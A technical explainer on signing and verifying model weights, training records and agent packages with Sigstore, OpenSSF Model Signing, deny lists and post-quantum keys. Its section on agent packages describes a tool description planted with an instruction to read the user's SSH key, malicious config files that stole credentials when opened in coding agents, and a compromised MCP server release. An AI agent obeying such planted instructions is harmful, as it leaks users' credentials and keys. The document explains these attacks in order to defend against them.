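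Accounts differ on how often Sigstore replaces the log. NVIDIA describes yearly logs, which fits the year in the log's address. Sigstore's introduction to Rekor v2 gives an interval of about six months, and the number after the year in the address allows for a second log in the same year. Sigstore runs the logs, so six months is the better figure to plan for, although this was a plan stated in October 2025, not a record of past replacements. The schedule affects only signers who opt in to v2, and Sigstore has promised a year's notice before freezing v1.

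As with any change to Sigstore's keys, a cluster with an older trusted root file will reject genuine models recorded in the new log. If the developer uses v2, the operators should therefore expect to replace the file at least twice a year. Models signed before the change still verify, and will continue to after the replacement, because newer files keep the keys of frozen logs.

Out-of-date settings also affect signers. NVIDIA's AICR tool chooses a log from a downloaded list that shows when each log is in use. If the copy is old and the v2 log on it has passed its end date, AICR falls back to Rekor v1 and records only a warning. The signature still verifies, but it is in Rekor v1, which NVIDIA can't feasibly monitor.

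### Three signatures from a stolen key

Rotation deals with future releases. After a theft, the cluster also has to decide which existing signatures to believe. Suppose the developer signs with a pinned key and records every signature in a log:

| Actual date | Event | Date written in the signature | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The developer signs version 1.0 | 10 January | 4,210 |
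| 3 March | A thief copies the private key | | The log has 5,100 entries |
| 20 March | The thief signs a malicious version 1.1 | 20 March | 5,880 |
| 25 March | The thief signs a malicious version 1.0.1 | 5 February | 5,940 |
| 1 April | The developer discovers the theft | | |

All three signatures are mathematically valid. OpenPGP signatures include a signing time and minisign's trusted comment can include one, but whoever holds the private key chooses what to write there. The operators could adopt any of these rules:

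| Rule | Version 1.0 | Malicious 1.1 | Backdated 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on trusting the key | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Reject everything signed with the key | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Trust the signer's date if it is before 3 March | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Require an independent timestamp from before 3 March | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Require a log entry among the first 5,100 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

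With only a pinned key, the cluster must either reject the genuine model or accept at least one of the thief's. A timestamp authority lets the cluster tell them apart because the thief can't get a February timestamp in March without the authority's help or its signing key. The log lets the cluster tell them apart by the order of their entries, even if nobody trusts the log's clock. To place a malicious entry among the first 5,100, the operator would have to change part of the tree that earlier checkpoints already cover.

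The developer must collect this evidence when making each signature. A timestamp obtained in April shows only that version 1.0 existed by April, when the thief already had the key.

Developers also rarely know exactly when a key was stolen. The safe cutoff is the last date they're sure the key was secure, say 15 February. The cluster would then reject any genuine release from the second half of February, and the developer would have to sign it again with a new key.

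Operators who rely on a pinned key alone can recover some of this evidence from their own records. If the cluster recorded the digest of version 1.0's manifest when it installed the model in January, that record shows the manifest is older than the theft. Such a record doesn't help if they never installed the model or if an intruder could have edited the record.

The verifier must also compare the trusted time with the period when the key was valid. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), sigstore-go didn't do this for developers' own long-lived keys before version 1.2.1, so setting an end date for such a key had no effect.

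### What short-lived certificates leave to revoke

A Fulcio certificate usually expires before anyone could discover that its private key was stolen and publish a revocation, so Sigstore users have little need for lists of revoked certificates.

Operators still need a *deny list* to reject bad releases signed while the certificate was valid. The list names the artefacts, keys and identities that the verifier must refuse even if every signature checks out. The certificates on TanStack's 84 malicious packages expired within minutes, but the signatures were made before then and will verify for as long as the cluster trusts Sigstore's keys.

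| What went wrong | What the deny list should name |
|---|---|
| One release is malicious or has a serious flaw | The digests of its manifest and of the bad files |
| An attacker took over the release workflow | The workflow's identity, for signatures made during the intrusion |
| A thief copied a pinned key | The key, for log entries after the cut-off |

The first row includes the files because someone who still had signing access could list the same malicious weights in a new manifest. The second row needs a time period because permanently banning the workflow's identity would also block the developer's genuine releases. If someone steals one of Sigstore's own keys, the operators need a new trusted root file instead.

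With TUF, a client accepts only files in the current targets list, so the developer withdraws a model by signing a new list without it. Python's plan would let PyPI remove a malicious package in this way. An attacker can't exploit an omission from the targets list, as they could if the developer forgot to add one of several malicious files to a deny list. But the cluster may already be running a model when it is removed from the targets list, and the operators can't tell from the removal whether the model is dangerous or merely out of date. If it were on a deny list, they would know to stop running it.

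### Carrying deny lists into the cluster

The developer could send the cluster a list like this every Monday, with the digests shortened:

```
deny-list   example-lab
number      43
issued      2026-04-06
expires     2026-04-20
artefact    sha256 03d7...b15a        malicious weights
key         RWQf6LRC...               log entries after 5,100
identity    release.yml on main       2026-03-20 to 2026-03-22
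```

Each list should include every entry from earlier lists, so that a cluster that missed list 42 can go straight to list 43 without missing any entries. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the list's number is higher than the last one it accepted, and rejects the list if it has expired. It then applies the entries to models already on the cluster as well as to new imports.

The developer must not sign the list with the release key, because a thief who stole that key could sign an empty list numbered 44 and cancel the revocation. Requiring signatures from two of three separate keys, all stored offline, would be safer. A thief who got these keys could still issue a list numbered 999,999, so the cluster needs TUF's remedy for fast-forward attacks, which is to forget the old number when a new root file replaces the deny-list keys.

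Each batch should contain the deny list, the latest trusted root file if the cluster uses Sigstore, and every TUF root version newer than the one the cluster has. PEP 458 forbids PyPI from deleting old root files because a client that has been offline for years may need them all.

Operators must decide in advance what a cluster does if its current list expires before a new one arrives. It can *fail open*, which means it keeps using the old list, or *fail closed*, which means it stops accepting models. Suppose list 42 arrives on Monday 30 March and expires after 14 days, and the developer announces the theft on Wednesday 1 April. List 43 would normally arrive five days after the announcement, but an attacker withholds it. A cluster that fails closed stops accepting models on 13 April, 12 days after the announcement, while one that fails open could go on accepting the thief's models indefinitely.

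Failing closed lets anyone who can block the transfers stop the cluster. A hospital that depends on a model may lose more from a sudden shutdown than from running last month's version for another week. TUF clients must report expired files and abandon the update, but the framework leaves further decisions to the application. In 2025, Kali's package manager refused a new index it couldn't verify and kept using the previous one, so machines continued to run but received no updates.

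The cluster can do the same by refusing new imports as soon as the list expires. Models it has already checked continue to run, and an alarm prompts the operators to telephone the developer. The operators should also set a later deadline for shutting down the running models, since an attacker may be withholding a warning about one of them.

### Larger keys for quantum-resistant signatures

All these keys will eventually need replacing with a different kind, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 or ECDSA private key (Sigstore mostly uses ECDSA) from its public key. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that Google aims to finish moving to *post-quantum* algorithms, which resist such attacks, by 2029, and that Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt have made similar commitments. Sigstore (2025) lists earlier deadlines for some users, including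 a US government policy that requires new algorithms in certain products from January 2027.

Hash functions are in much less danger. A quantum computer would reduce a 256-bit digest to the equivalent of 128 bits of security, which is still far too much to break. The digests in manifests and the Merkle trees in logs can therefore stay as they are, but the signatures on manifests, certificates, timestamps and checkpoints have to change, including those made by witnesses.

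| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 bytes | 70 to 72 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | Tens of bytes | Around 10 kilobytes |

Sigstore chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA for its smaller signatures. In March 2026, Sigstore maintainer Hayden-IO (2026) wrote that cryptographers generally consider ML-DSA-44 sufficient and that the larger versions are mainly for special cases such as government requirements. Cloudflare expects better algorithms eventually, but not in time for the first migration.

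A few extra kilobytes make no difference to someone transferring a hundred gigabytes of weights. They matter to a log with a very large number of entries. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, demonstrated three ways of adding ML-DSA to Sigstore:

| Design | Bundle size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | 6.5 KB | No protection against quantum computers |
| Second signature on log checkpoints and log timestamps | 16.9 KB | Certificates remain forgeable |
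| Second signature in every certificate | 43.6 KB | Certificates are about ten times larger |
| One pair of signatures for a whole batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | Every client must change, and signers wait for a batch to fill |

In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO proposed adding post-quantum signatures to the checkpoints first. The rest of Sigstore could then change more slowly, because an attacker who forged a certificate would still have to record the signature in the log, where the developer could find it. But the cluster would accept the forged certificate in the meantime, and its operators would depend on the developer monitoring the log and on a deny list arriving in time.

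Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* has since described a larger redesign of Sigstore, centred on the log, that reduces the data needed for verification to a signed checkpoint. The verifier would presumably still need an inclusion proof, though this consists of small digests. Signers would keep their readable identities, and a new format for log entries would avoid storing large post-quantum signatures. The published summary doesn't explain how the log would check identities or how verifiers would establish the time. If checkpoints replace most other evidence, the cluster will depend even more heavily on the log's key and on independent witnesses. Some of the groundwork exists, since the log software behind Rekor v2 supports ML-DSA and Google's test witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures.

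### What long-lived pinned keys will require

Sigstore can deliver its new keys to verifiers through TUF, but every developer with a pinned key must generate a new one and get it to every customer. People can read OpenBSD's keys aloud over the telephone, but an ML-DSA-44 key is about 1,750 characters long, so the developer would read out a digest of it instead.

The developer has to finish this change before anyone can forge the old signatures. Once an attacker can calculate the private half of key 1, a statement signed with key 1 no longer proves that key 2 is genuine. The operators of a cluster that missed the overlap would then have to install key 2 by hand, as Kali's users did.

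During the overlap, the developer can sign each manifest with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. Once the operators have installed both keys, the cluster should require both signatures. If it accepted either one, an attacker could forge the Ed25519 signature and leave out the ML-DSA one. Requiring both also protects the cluster if somebody finds a flaw in ML-DSA, which is newer.

The cluster's own configuration must determine which algorithms it accepts. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a flaw in some libraries for web login tokens: they let the token specify its own algorithm. An attacker could write "none", and the library would accept the token without a signature. Sigstore now offers fixed combinations of signature algorithm and hash function, and operators of private instances can restrict which ones their services accept.

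Operators should also test whether their software can handle the larger files. In a TUF root file, five ML-DSA-44 keys and three signatures take up about 28 kilobytes, because TUF writes their 13,820 bytes in hexadecimal. Developers set a maximum size for the root files their clients download, and a limit of 20 kilobytes would block the update that introduces the new keys.

Old releases need protection too, since Trail of Bits expects some software signed today to remain in use for 20 years. The developer can cover all past models with one ML-DSA signature on a list of their manifests and digests, instead of signing each model again. The log's operator can protect the log's whole history by signing a single checkpoint with a post-quantum key, because the root digest covers every earlier entry. The developer and the operator must do this before forgery becomes practical, while they can still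 tell which old signatures are genuine.

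## Signing model weights and training artefacts

So far the three-file model has had a plain-text manifest and a separate signature. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation announced in June 2025, is a standard format for the same job. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, say OMS works for models of any format and size. It accepts signatures made with a pinned key or through a log, so developers who use it still have to choose between them.

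### Five layers in one signature file

Sigstore's model-signing program builds an OMS signature from the inside out:

| Layer | What it adds for the three-file model |
|---|---|
| File digests | 9c41...e07b, 51fa...2d90 and e8b3...76c4 |
| Manifest | The path of each file, paired with its digest |
| In-toto statement | A label that identifies the claim as a model signature |
| Envelope | The developer's signature on the statement |
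| Bundle | What a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or log proof |

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the pairs of path and digest as the statement's subjects, as in the build attestations discussed earlier. The statement can also hold other signed information, and Sigstore hopes to include the *model card*, a document that describes a model and how its developer made it.

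The envelope follows a format named Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Its signature covers the type of the content as well as the content itself:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, "DSSEv1" ‖ length of type ‖ type ‖ length of statement ‖ statement)

Including the type stops an attacker from presenting a signed statement as another kind of document, and including the lengths stops them from moving bytes from one field into the next.

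The signature stays in a separate file because putting signatures inside the models would mean changing every model format, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors work at companies such as Google, NVIDIA and IBM, published this guidance.

OMS uses Sigstore's bundle format for the outer layer even when the developer does not use Sigstore's services. For example, NVIDIA's signature files are named result.sigstore, although the company signs them with its own certificate. Operators who require a log entry should therefore check that the bundle contains one rather than rely on the file name.

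### Four ways to sign the same manifest

Only the outer two layers depend on how the developer signs. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the bundle contains the public key, the certificate chain or the log evidence, depending on the method. The verifier still has to supply something from outside the bundle:

| Signing method | In the bundle | What the cluster supplies |
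|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Public key | Its own copy of the developer's public key |
| Certificate | Certificate chain | The root certificate it trusts |
| Hardware token | The same as for a bare key or certificate | The public key exported from the token, or the root certificate |
| Sigstore | Short-lived certificate and log entry | The expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's keys |

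As with SSH signatures, the verifier must not trust the enclosed public key, so the program asks for a key file when it verifies.

A developer who signs other releases with an Ed25519 key on a hardware token can't use that key with the program and may need a new one. The program reaches tokens through PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices, and accepts only keys on three curves standardised by the US government (P-256, P-384 and P-521).

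With a pinned key, the complete procedure for the three-file model is:

```
# developer
model_signing sign key example-model \
    --private_key example-lab.priv --signature example-model.sig

# cluster
model_signing verify key example-model \
    --signature example-model.sig --public_key example-lab.pub
```

With Sigstore, it becomes:

```
# developer's release workflow
model_signing sign sigstore example-model --signature example-model.sig

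# cluster
model_signing verify sigstore example-model \
    --signature example-model.sig \
    --identity "$WORKFLOW" --identity_provider "$ISSUER"
```

In both cases the verifier checks the signature, then makes a manifest from the files on disk and compares it with the signed one. For Sigstore, it also needs the service's keys, which it can read from a file through the `--trust_config` option. That option is meant for private Sigstore instances, but Sigstore also publishes an example file for its public service, so the cluster's operators can bring one in with the model. They should test the command on a machine with no network before depending on it.

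Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every training pipeline, arguing in part that a rogue insider then can't release models as if the company had signed them. This overstates the protection, because logging makes such a release detectable but doesn't prevent it.

### Extra, missing and renamed files

In-toto matches artefacts by digest alone, but OMS also compares paths:

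| Change to the model directory | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes config.json | A listed path is missing | Fails |
| Someone adds weights.pkl | A path is not in the manifest | Fails under strict verification |
| Someone renames the weights file | One path is missing and another is extra | Fails |
| The tokenizer and configuration swap names | Both paths have the wrong digest | Fails |
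| Someone edits a file that the verifier ignores | Nothing | Passes |

When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed model, the program reported a mismatch. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to agent skills rather than models, says strict verification should fail if there are extra files.

If the cluster ignored unsigned files, an attacker could leave the signed safetensors weights alone and add a pickle file that the loading program might load instead. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them, but a file in Python's older pickle format can run code when a program opens it.

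Less strict verification can be reasonable because some *model hubs*, websites that host models for download, offer the same weights in several formats, and a user may want only one. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, one advantage of separate digests is that users can verify only the files they need. This is safe if the loading program opens only the verified files. The simplest way to ensure this is to copy them into an empty directory and load the model from there.

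The signer and the verifier must also ignore the same paths, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. Its example leaves out README.md, and the program skips Git's own files by default. An attacker can change anything on the ignore list without affecting the verification result, so operators should set that list themselves rather than copy it from instructions delivered with the model.

Honest mistakes can also make verification fail. IBM tells users of its Granite models to fetch the weights with Git LFS before checking the signature. Otherwise, the directory may contain small placeholder files whose digests don't match the signed ones.

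### Hashing a hundred gigabytes

Signing takes a fraction of a second whatever the size of the model. The time goes into reading and hashing the weights, and the cluster has to do this at least once for every release. PyPI's *Model Signing*, the page for an early version of the program, gives times for a 14-gigabyte language model, Falcon-7B:

| Computer | Hashing method | Time to verify | Speed |
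|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | Directory as a tree | 11.8 s | 1.2 GB/s |
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | Parallel 1 GB shards | 1.8 s | 7.8 GB/s |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | Directory as a tree | 122 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | Parallel 1 GB shards | 123 s | 0.11 GB/s |

At these speeds, 100 gigabytes would take between 13 seconds and about 15 minutes. The developers ran each test only once, so the figures are rough. They are consistent with *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), which puts SHA-256 verification of a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor at several minutes.

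SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before, so several processors can't share the work on one digest. They can hash different files at the same time, but this helps little if one weights file makes up most of the model. The program can therefore divide a large file *F* into pieces of fixed size, or *shards*, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ, and compute a separate digest for each:

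*d*ᵢ = SHA-256(*F*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *m*

The manifest then lists every shard's position and digest. A hundred gigabytes in 1 GB shards needs 100 digests, or 3,200 bytes.

Sharding made verification more than six times faster on the large computer. The 14-gigabyte model gave only about 14 shards, which left most of the 48 processors idle and limited the speedup. Sharding made no difference on the small computer, probably because the disk was the bottleneck. That computer had too little memory to hold the model, and it read a 2.8-gigabyte model at roughly the same speed. Operators with slow storage would gain more from faster disks than from more processors.

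Sharding reduces compatibility because the cluster must use the developer's shard size, and shard digests don't match the whole-file digest that a build attestation would list. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing one root digest over the manifest so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value.

If checking is slow, operators may also verify a model once and load it many times. Someone could change the files between loads, or even between a check and the load immediately after it if the program reads the files a second time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns of this risk when data moves between ordinary memory and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, and proposes checking the weights on the GPU. Operators can get much of the benefit by making the storage read-only once verification succeeds.

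### Manifests too large for a log

A log stores digests of models rather than the models themselves because everyone who monitors it has to read the entries. A thousand models of a hundred gigabytes each come to 100 terabytes, while their SHA-256 digests fit in 32 kilobytes. Entries are also permanent, so if the log stored whole models, it could not remove one that turned out to contain someone's private data or stolen material.

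The attestation itself can still be large. If a dataset has a million images, and each image's path and digest together take 150 bytes, the manifest is 150 megabytes. The envelope's text encoding increases this to 200 megabytes. Signers using Sigstore's Rekor v1 send the whole envelope to the log for processing, which is not a problem for the three-file model but might be for the dataset. Rekor v2 clients send a digest of the envelope instead.

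A developer who stays with v1 can save the long list as a file and sign a short manifest that contains only that file's digest. The verifier first checks the list against the manifest, then checks the images against the list.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed each model it publishes in its NGC catalogue just before release, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users verify models with NVIDIA's certificate, which is closer to using a pinned key than to keyless signing. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying models don't require a log proof, whereas AICR's verifier does.

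Loading a model from NGC doesn't verify its signature by default. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its container for running models, automatically compares checksums but leaves signature verification to the user. The user has to look up which model version the container uses, download that version and its signature, fetch the certificate and run the verification command.

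This procedure has two gaps. First, the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service that is the expected source of the models in the signing instructions, so it should reach the cluster by another route. Second, the user verifies a separately downloaded copy of the model, while the container normally downloads its own. Unless operators make the container load the verified copy, they will run files they have not checked.

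Other publishers have gone less far:

| Publisher or hub | Method | Status | Who checks the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA's certificate | All of NVIDIA's own models | The user, separately from loading |
| IBM Granite | Sigstore, with an IBM identity | Experimental | The user |
| Kaggle | Sigstore, with the uploader's identity | Prototype in 2025 | The hub; users can repeat the check |
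| Red Hat | Sigstore, in a demonstration | Outside its supported products in April 2025 | The user |
| Hugging Face | The model publisher's choice | Publishers can put a signature beside a model | The user, in the published examples |

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the model hubs Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to release. In both Sigstore's and Red Hat's examples for models from Hugging Face, the user runs a separate command after downloading. Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face among its hopes.

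OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs each model automatically when someone uploads it. The hub acts as the login provider, confirms the uploader's account to Sigstore and stores the signature. Developers don't have to learn anything new, which is probably the only way to get most models signed. But if an attacker changed the weights between training and upload, the hub would sign the changed version. As with any login provider, an attacker who controlled the hub could also sign in any user's name. Users who want an independent check need to run the verification command on their own computer, because the case study's verification notebook runs on the hub.

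Google (2023) was working to build verification into the functions that machine-learning software uses to save and load models. In 2025, Sigstore still described this as something its program made possible. For now, the closest option to automatic checking is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, the software that many clusters use to start and manage programs. Before a program that uses a model starts, the add-on verifies the model and blocks the program if the check fails. The add-on can use a pinned key, which would suit the disconnected cluster.

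Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* calls the add-on an early proof of concept. The add-on checks only programs that carry a certain label when they start, so anyone who can omit the label can avoid the check. To prevent this, operators would need another rule that rejects unlabelled programs.

### Linking a dataset to the released weights

Signed weights show who released a model, but not what went into it. A developer can document that by signing a record at each stage of development, listing the digests of the inputs and the output. The Coalition for Secure AI adds signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test.

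Suppose a medical team adapts the three-file model for hospitals by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Another team then *quantises* the result, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. With invented digests, the records are:

| Stage | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare data | Data team | Raw text b7e2...40c9; cleaning code 1f0d...a3e8 | Dataset d41f...88c2 |
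| Train | Training platform | Dataset d41f...88c2; training code 4be2...19d0 | Weights 9c41...e07b |
| Fine-tune | Medical team | Weights 9c41...e07b; medical text 2be6...71fa | Weights c7d3...05be |
| Quantise | Deployment team | Weights c7d3...05be; conversion program 83a4...d61c | Weights 60f9...2ab7 |

The cluster starts with the hash of the weights on its disk, 60f9...2ab7, and finds the record that lists it as an output. That record lists c7d3...05be as an input, which leads to the fine-tuning record, and so on back to the raw text. The operators also need a policy that states who may sign the record for each stage. Otherwise an attacker could sign a false quantisation record that links a malicious file to genuine inputs.

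Training runs also save the weights at intervals so that they can resume after a fault. Engineers call these saved weights checkpoints, but they are unrelated to the checkpoints of a transparency log. An attacker who alters saved weights can influence everything trained from them. The training platform should therefore sign each set of weights when saving it and verify the signature before resuming.

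Tools for signing datasets are less settled than tools for signing weights. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues include datasets among the files that OMS can cover, and NVIDIA says its model signing extends to supporting code, documentation and datasets. But the project's developers listed dataset signatures as future work in April 2025. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and signing such a list doesn't protect the content of the pages, which can change before someone downloads them for training. The developer therefore has to hash the downloaded files.

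### Where conversion breaks the chain

Quantisation changes almost every byte of the weights, so the original signature can't verify the result. Even converting a model to another file format without changing any of the numbers produces a new digest. Many people run models that third parties have converted, and they can't use the developer's signature to check these models without a record of the conversion.

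The Coalition for Secure AI says whoever makes such a change should sign the new model and pass on the information they verified about the old one. The signature shows the cluster's operators who did the conversion, but they then have to trust that person as well as the developer. If the conversion always gives the same output, they can avoid this by carrying in the original weights, running the recorded version of the conversion program and comparing digests, much as a rebuilder does with ordinary software. If the program gives slightly different numbers each time, an approximate match is weaker evidence, because someone could hide a deliberate change among the small differences.

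Test results don't carry over to a converted model either. A laboratory's signed statement that it tested 9c41...e07b is not direct evidence about the quantised model, 60f9...2ab7, whose answers may differ. Someone has to repeat the tests on the quantised model or decide that the difference is acceptable.

Chains also break where one participant never signed anything. The coalition sets out three levels of maturity: signed files, linked signatures, and detailed records that automated policies can check. NVIDIA's and IBM's published instructions for verifying models cover only the first level. The coalition advises organisations to fall back to partial verification when a supplier's records are incomplete. If the cluster falls back automatically, an attacker can delete a record to have the lower standard applied. The operators should instead list the suppliers whose incomplete records they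 will accept, and require full records from everyone else.

### A valid signature on a false training record

The training record lists dataset d41f...88c2 as the platform's training input and weights 9c41...e07b as its output. The signature proves that the platform's key signed the record. It doesn't prove that the training program read the whole dataset, or that it read nothing else. A developer who secretly added copyrighted books or poisoned examples could sign the same record.

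Independent parties can check ordinary software by rebuilding it, but retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars. Even an honest second run usually gives different weights, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and the small rounding differences accumulate. An auditor could instead rerun a short stretch of training between two saved sets of weights and check whether the result is close to the later set. This tests only the stretches the auditor chooses, and the developer has to hand over the data and code.

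The coalition proposes tying every claim to an identity, so that users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This works if the signer is a company with a reputation to lose and somebody discovers the lie. The coalition goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature on a faulty model is evidence that the producer released it.

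Google (2025) states that signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Users can rely less on the developer's word if hardware produces part of the record. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, measure its code and sign a report of the measurement with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. Project Atlas, a research system from Intel Labs, combines such hardware with a transparency log and linked records of each stage in a model's development. The coalition mentions Project Atlas in connection with C2PA, a standard best known for recording the history of photographs and videos.

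If the protected program also hashes the data as it reads it, a developer can no longer just type in the name of a different dataset. The user has to trust the processor's manufacturer and know that the measured program does what its authors claim. The hardware also cannot detect whether the data was poisoned before it arrived.

### Models that nobody has announced

A log entry can reveal an unannounced model through its repository's name, and training records make the problem worse because there are so many of them. If the developer logs a signature every time a training run saves its weights, say every six hours, outsiders can see when the run started, paused and ended. If the developer also published the training records themselves, anyone could hash a well-known public dataset and check whether its digest appears among the inputs.

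The developer can sign internal records with a private key or through a private Sigstore instance, which the model-signing program supports, and use the public log only at release. The developer should sign releases with a separate identity or key. If customers accept only that identity or key, someone who steals an internal key can't use it to sign a model that customers will load.

The developer may later want to prove that the training records existed before the release, without revealing how many there were. They can combine each week's records in a Merkle tree and log only its root every Monday, even for weeks with no records. After the release, an inclusion proof can show that a particular record is at least as old as that week's entry, but not that the record is true.

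Signing a confidential model for a single customer is harder, because the cluster needs a log proof for weights whose existence should stay secret from the public. A pinned key works better than a Fulcio certificate in this case. The developer can generate a key pair for this customer alone, give the public key to the operators in person and record the signatures in Rekor or Sigsum. The public sees only entries under an unfamiliar key, and the developer can monitor those entries.

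## Signing agent packages

Operators of the disconnected cluster may also want to run an *agent*, a program that lets a model take actions such as searching files. Agents gain new abilities by loading packages, which can contain code, written instructions, tool descriptions and a list of permissions. One common kind of package is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Another is a *skill*, a folder with a file of instructions, often called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. A developer can sign these packages in the same ways as model weights, but ordinary text in them can be as dangerous as code.

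### Instructions, unreviewed installs and remote servers

A model decides which tool to use by reading the tools' descriptions. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Security Field Guide* (2026) gives an example of a description containing an instruction to read the user's private SSH key before doing anything else. An attacker who adds such an instruction changes the agent's behaviour without editing any code. The tool runs with the permissions of the program that hosts the agent, so it can usually open any file the user can.

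Configuration files need the same protection. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that in June 2026 an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository. When a developer opened the repository in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, the files ran a program that stole credentials. A manifest that listed only source code would have missed these files.

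People also review these packages less. Bloom Security, which found the abandoned-name flaw in npm, told Help Net Security that agents install about 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. The estimate excludes dependencies and comes from dozens of organisations, which may not be representative.

Many MCP servers have no separate installation step. Socket's *@trigguard/mcp* shows a typical configuration, which starts the server with `npx -y @trigguard/mcp`. This command downloads the package if necessary and runs it immediately. The `-y` skips the confirmation prompt, and because the command gives no version number, the publisher decides which version runs. The server also sends requests to an online service, so part of its behaviour depends on code outside the package.

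Some MCP servers run entirely on their operator's computers, and the user receives only a web address, so the operator can change the server at any time after the user approves it. Data Science & Engineering Experts offer a tool, mcp-warden, that records a server's declared tools and raises an alarm if they change. It catches changes to a tool's description but misses changes to the underlying code if the description stays the same.

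### The dforge-mcp compromise

On 9 September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and could already push changes to the main branch. CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got this access, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine.

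The attacker first changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later they rewrote the workflow to publish without anyone present. Their first release, 0.2.20, failed to install. The second, 0.2.21, contained the malware and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

The package used trusted publishing, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had described as using credentials that attackers could not extract or reuse. This attacker didn't need to extract credentials because they could edit the authorised workflow. Version 0.2.21 therefore had valid provenance and would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK commented that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

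The malware was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. It ran when an agent started the server, not during installation, and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A user who installed 0.2.21 but never started it was unharmed, but a command like `npx -y` would have installed and started it in one step.

The attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit, which gives investigators an exact starting point. It could also have alerted the maintainer. An hourly scan at a random minute had a 59% chance of running while 0.2.21 was the latest version. If the maintainer needed 15 minutes to respond, the chance of an alert in time to shorten the exposure was 34%. The alert might also have gone to an account or computer that the attacker controlled.

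Users could have blocked both releases by also requiring a signature from a release key on a hardware token. The attacker's push access was enough to run the workflow but wouldn't have been enough to use the token. A key stored in a file on the developer's machine would have been much weaker protection if CloudSEK is right about the infection. Since npm doesn't check developers' own keys, users would have needed their own program to do so.

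When CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, the maintainer had not issued a warning, and the public vulnerability databases CloudSEK checked did not contain one. A deny list based on those databases would have omitted version 0.2.21 for at least 11 days.

Provenance was more useful in an attack on Mastra, a framework for building agents. Mastra's genuine releases come from a trusted workflow and have provenance. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* reports that the malicious releases lacked it. A user who required provenance could have refused them.

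Those releases also show why a manifest must cover dependencies. The attacker added only one line to each package, a dependency on easy-day-js version ^1.11.21. Version 1.11.21 was a harmless date library, so inspecting it would have revealed no malware. But the caret allows newer compatible versions, so npm installed 1.11.22, which contained the malware.

### What the MCP registry verifies

The official MCP registry stores descriptions of servers and links, while the packages stay on npm, PyPI and similar sites. Before publishing, a publisher must prove control of a name. According to pkg.go.dev, to publish io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp, a publisher must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or run a GitHub workflow in one of domdomegg's repositories. Publishers can also use a domain they control.

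The registry then checks that the package belongs to the same publisher. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* sets different rules for each type:

| Package type | Proof of ownership | Digest in the registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Server's name in package.json | Not required |
| PyPI and NuGet | Server's name in the README | Not required |
| Container image | Server's name in a label on the image | Optional, in place of a version tag |
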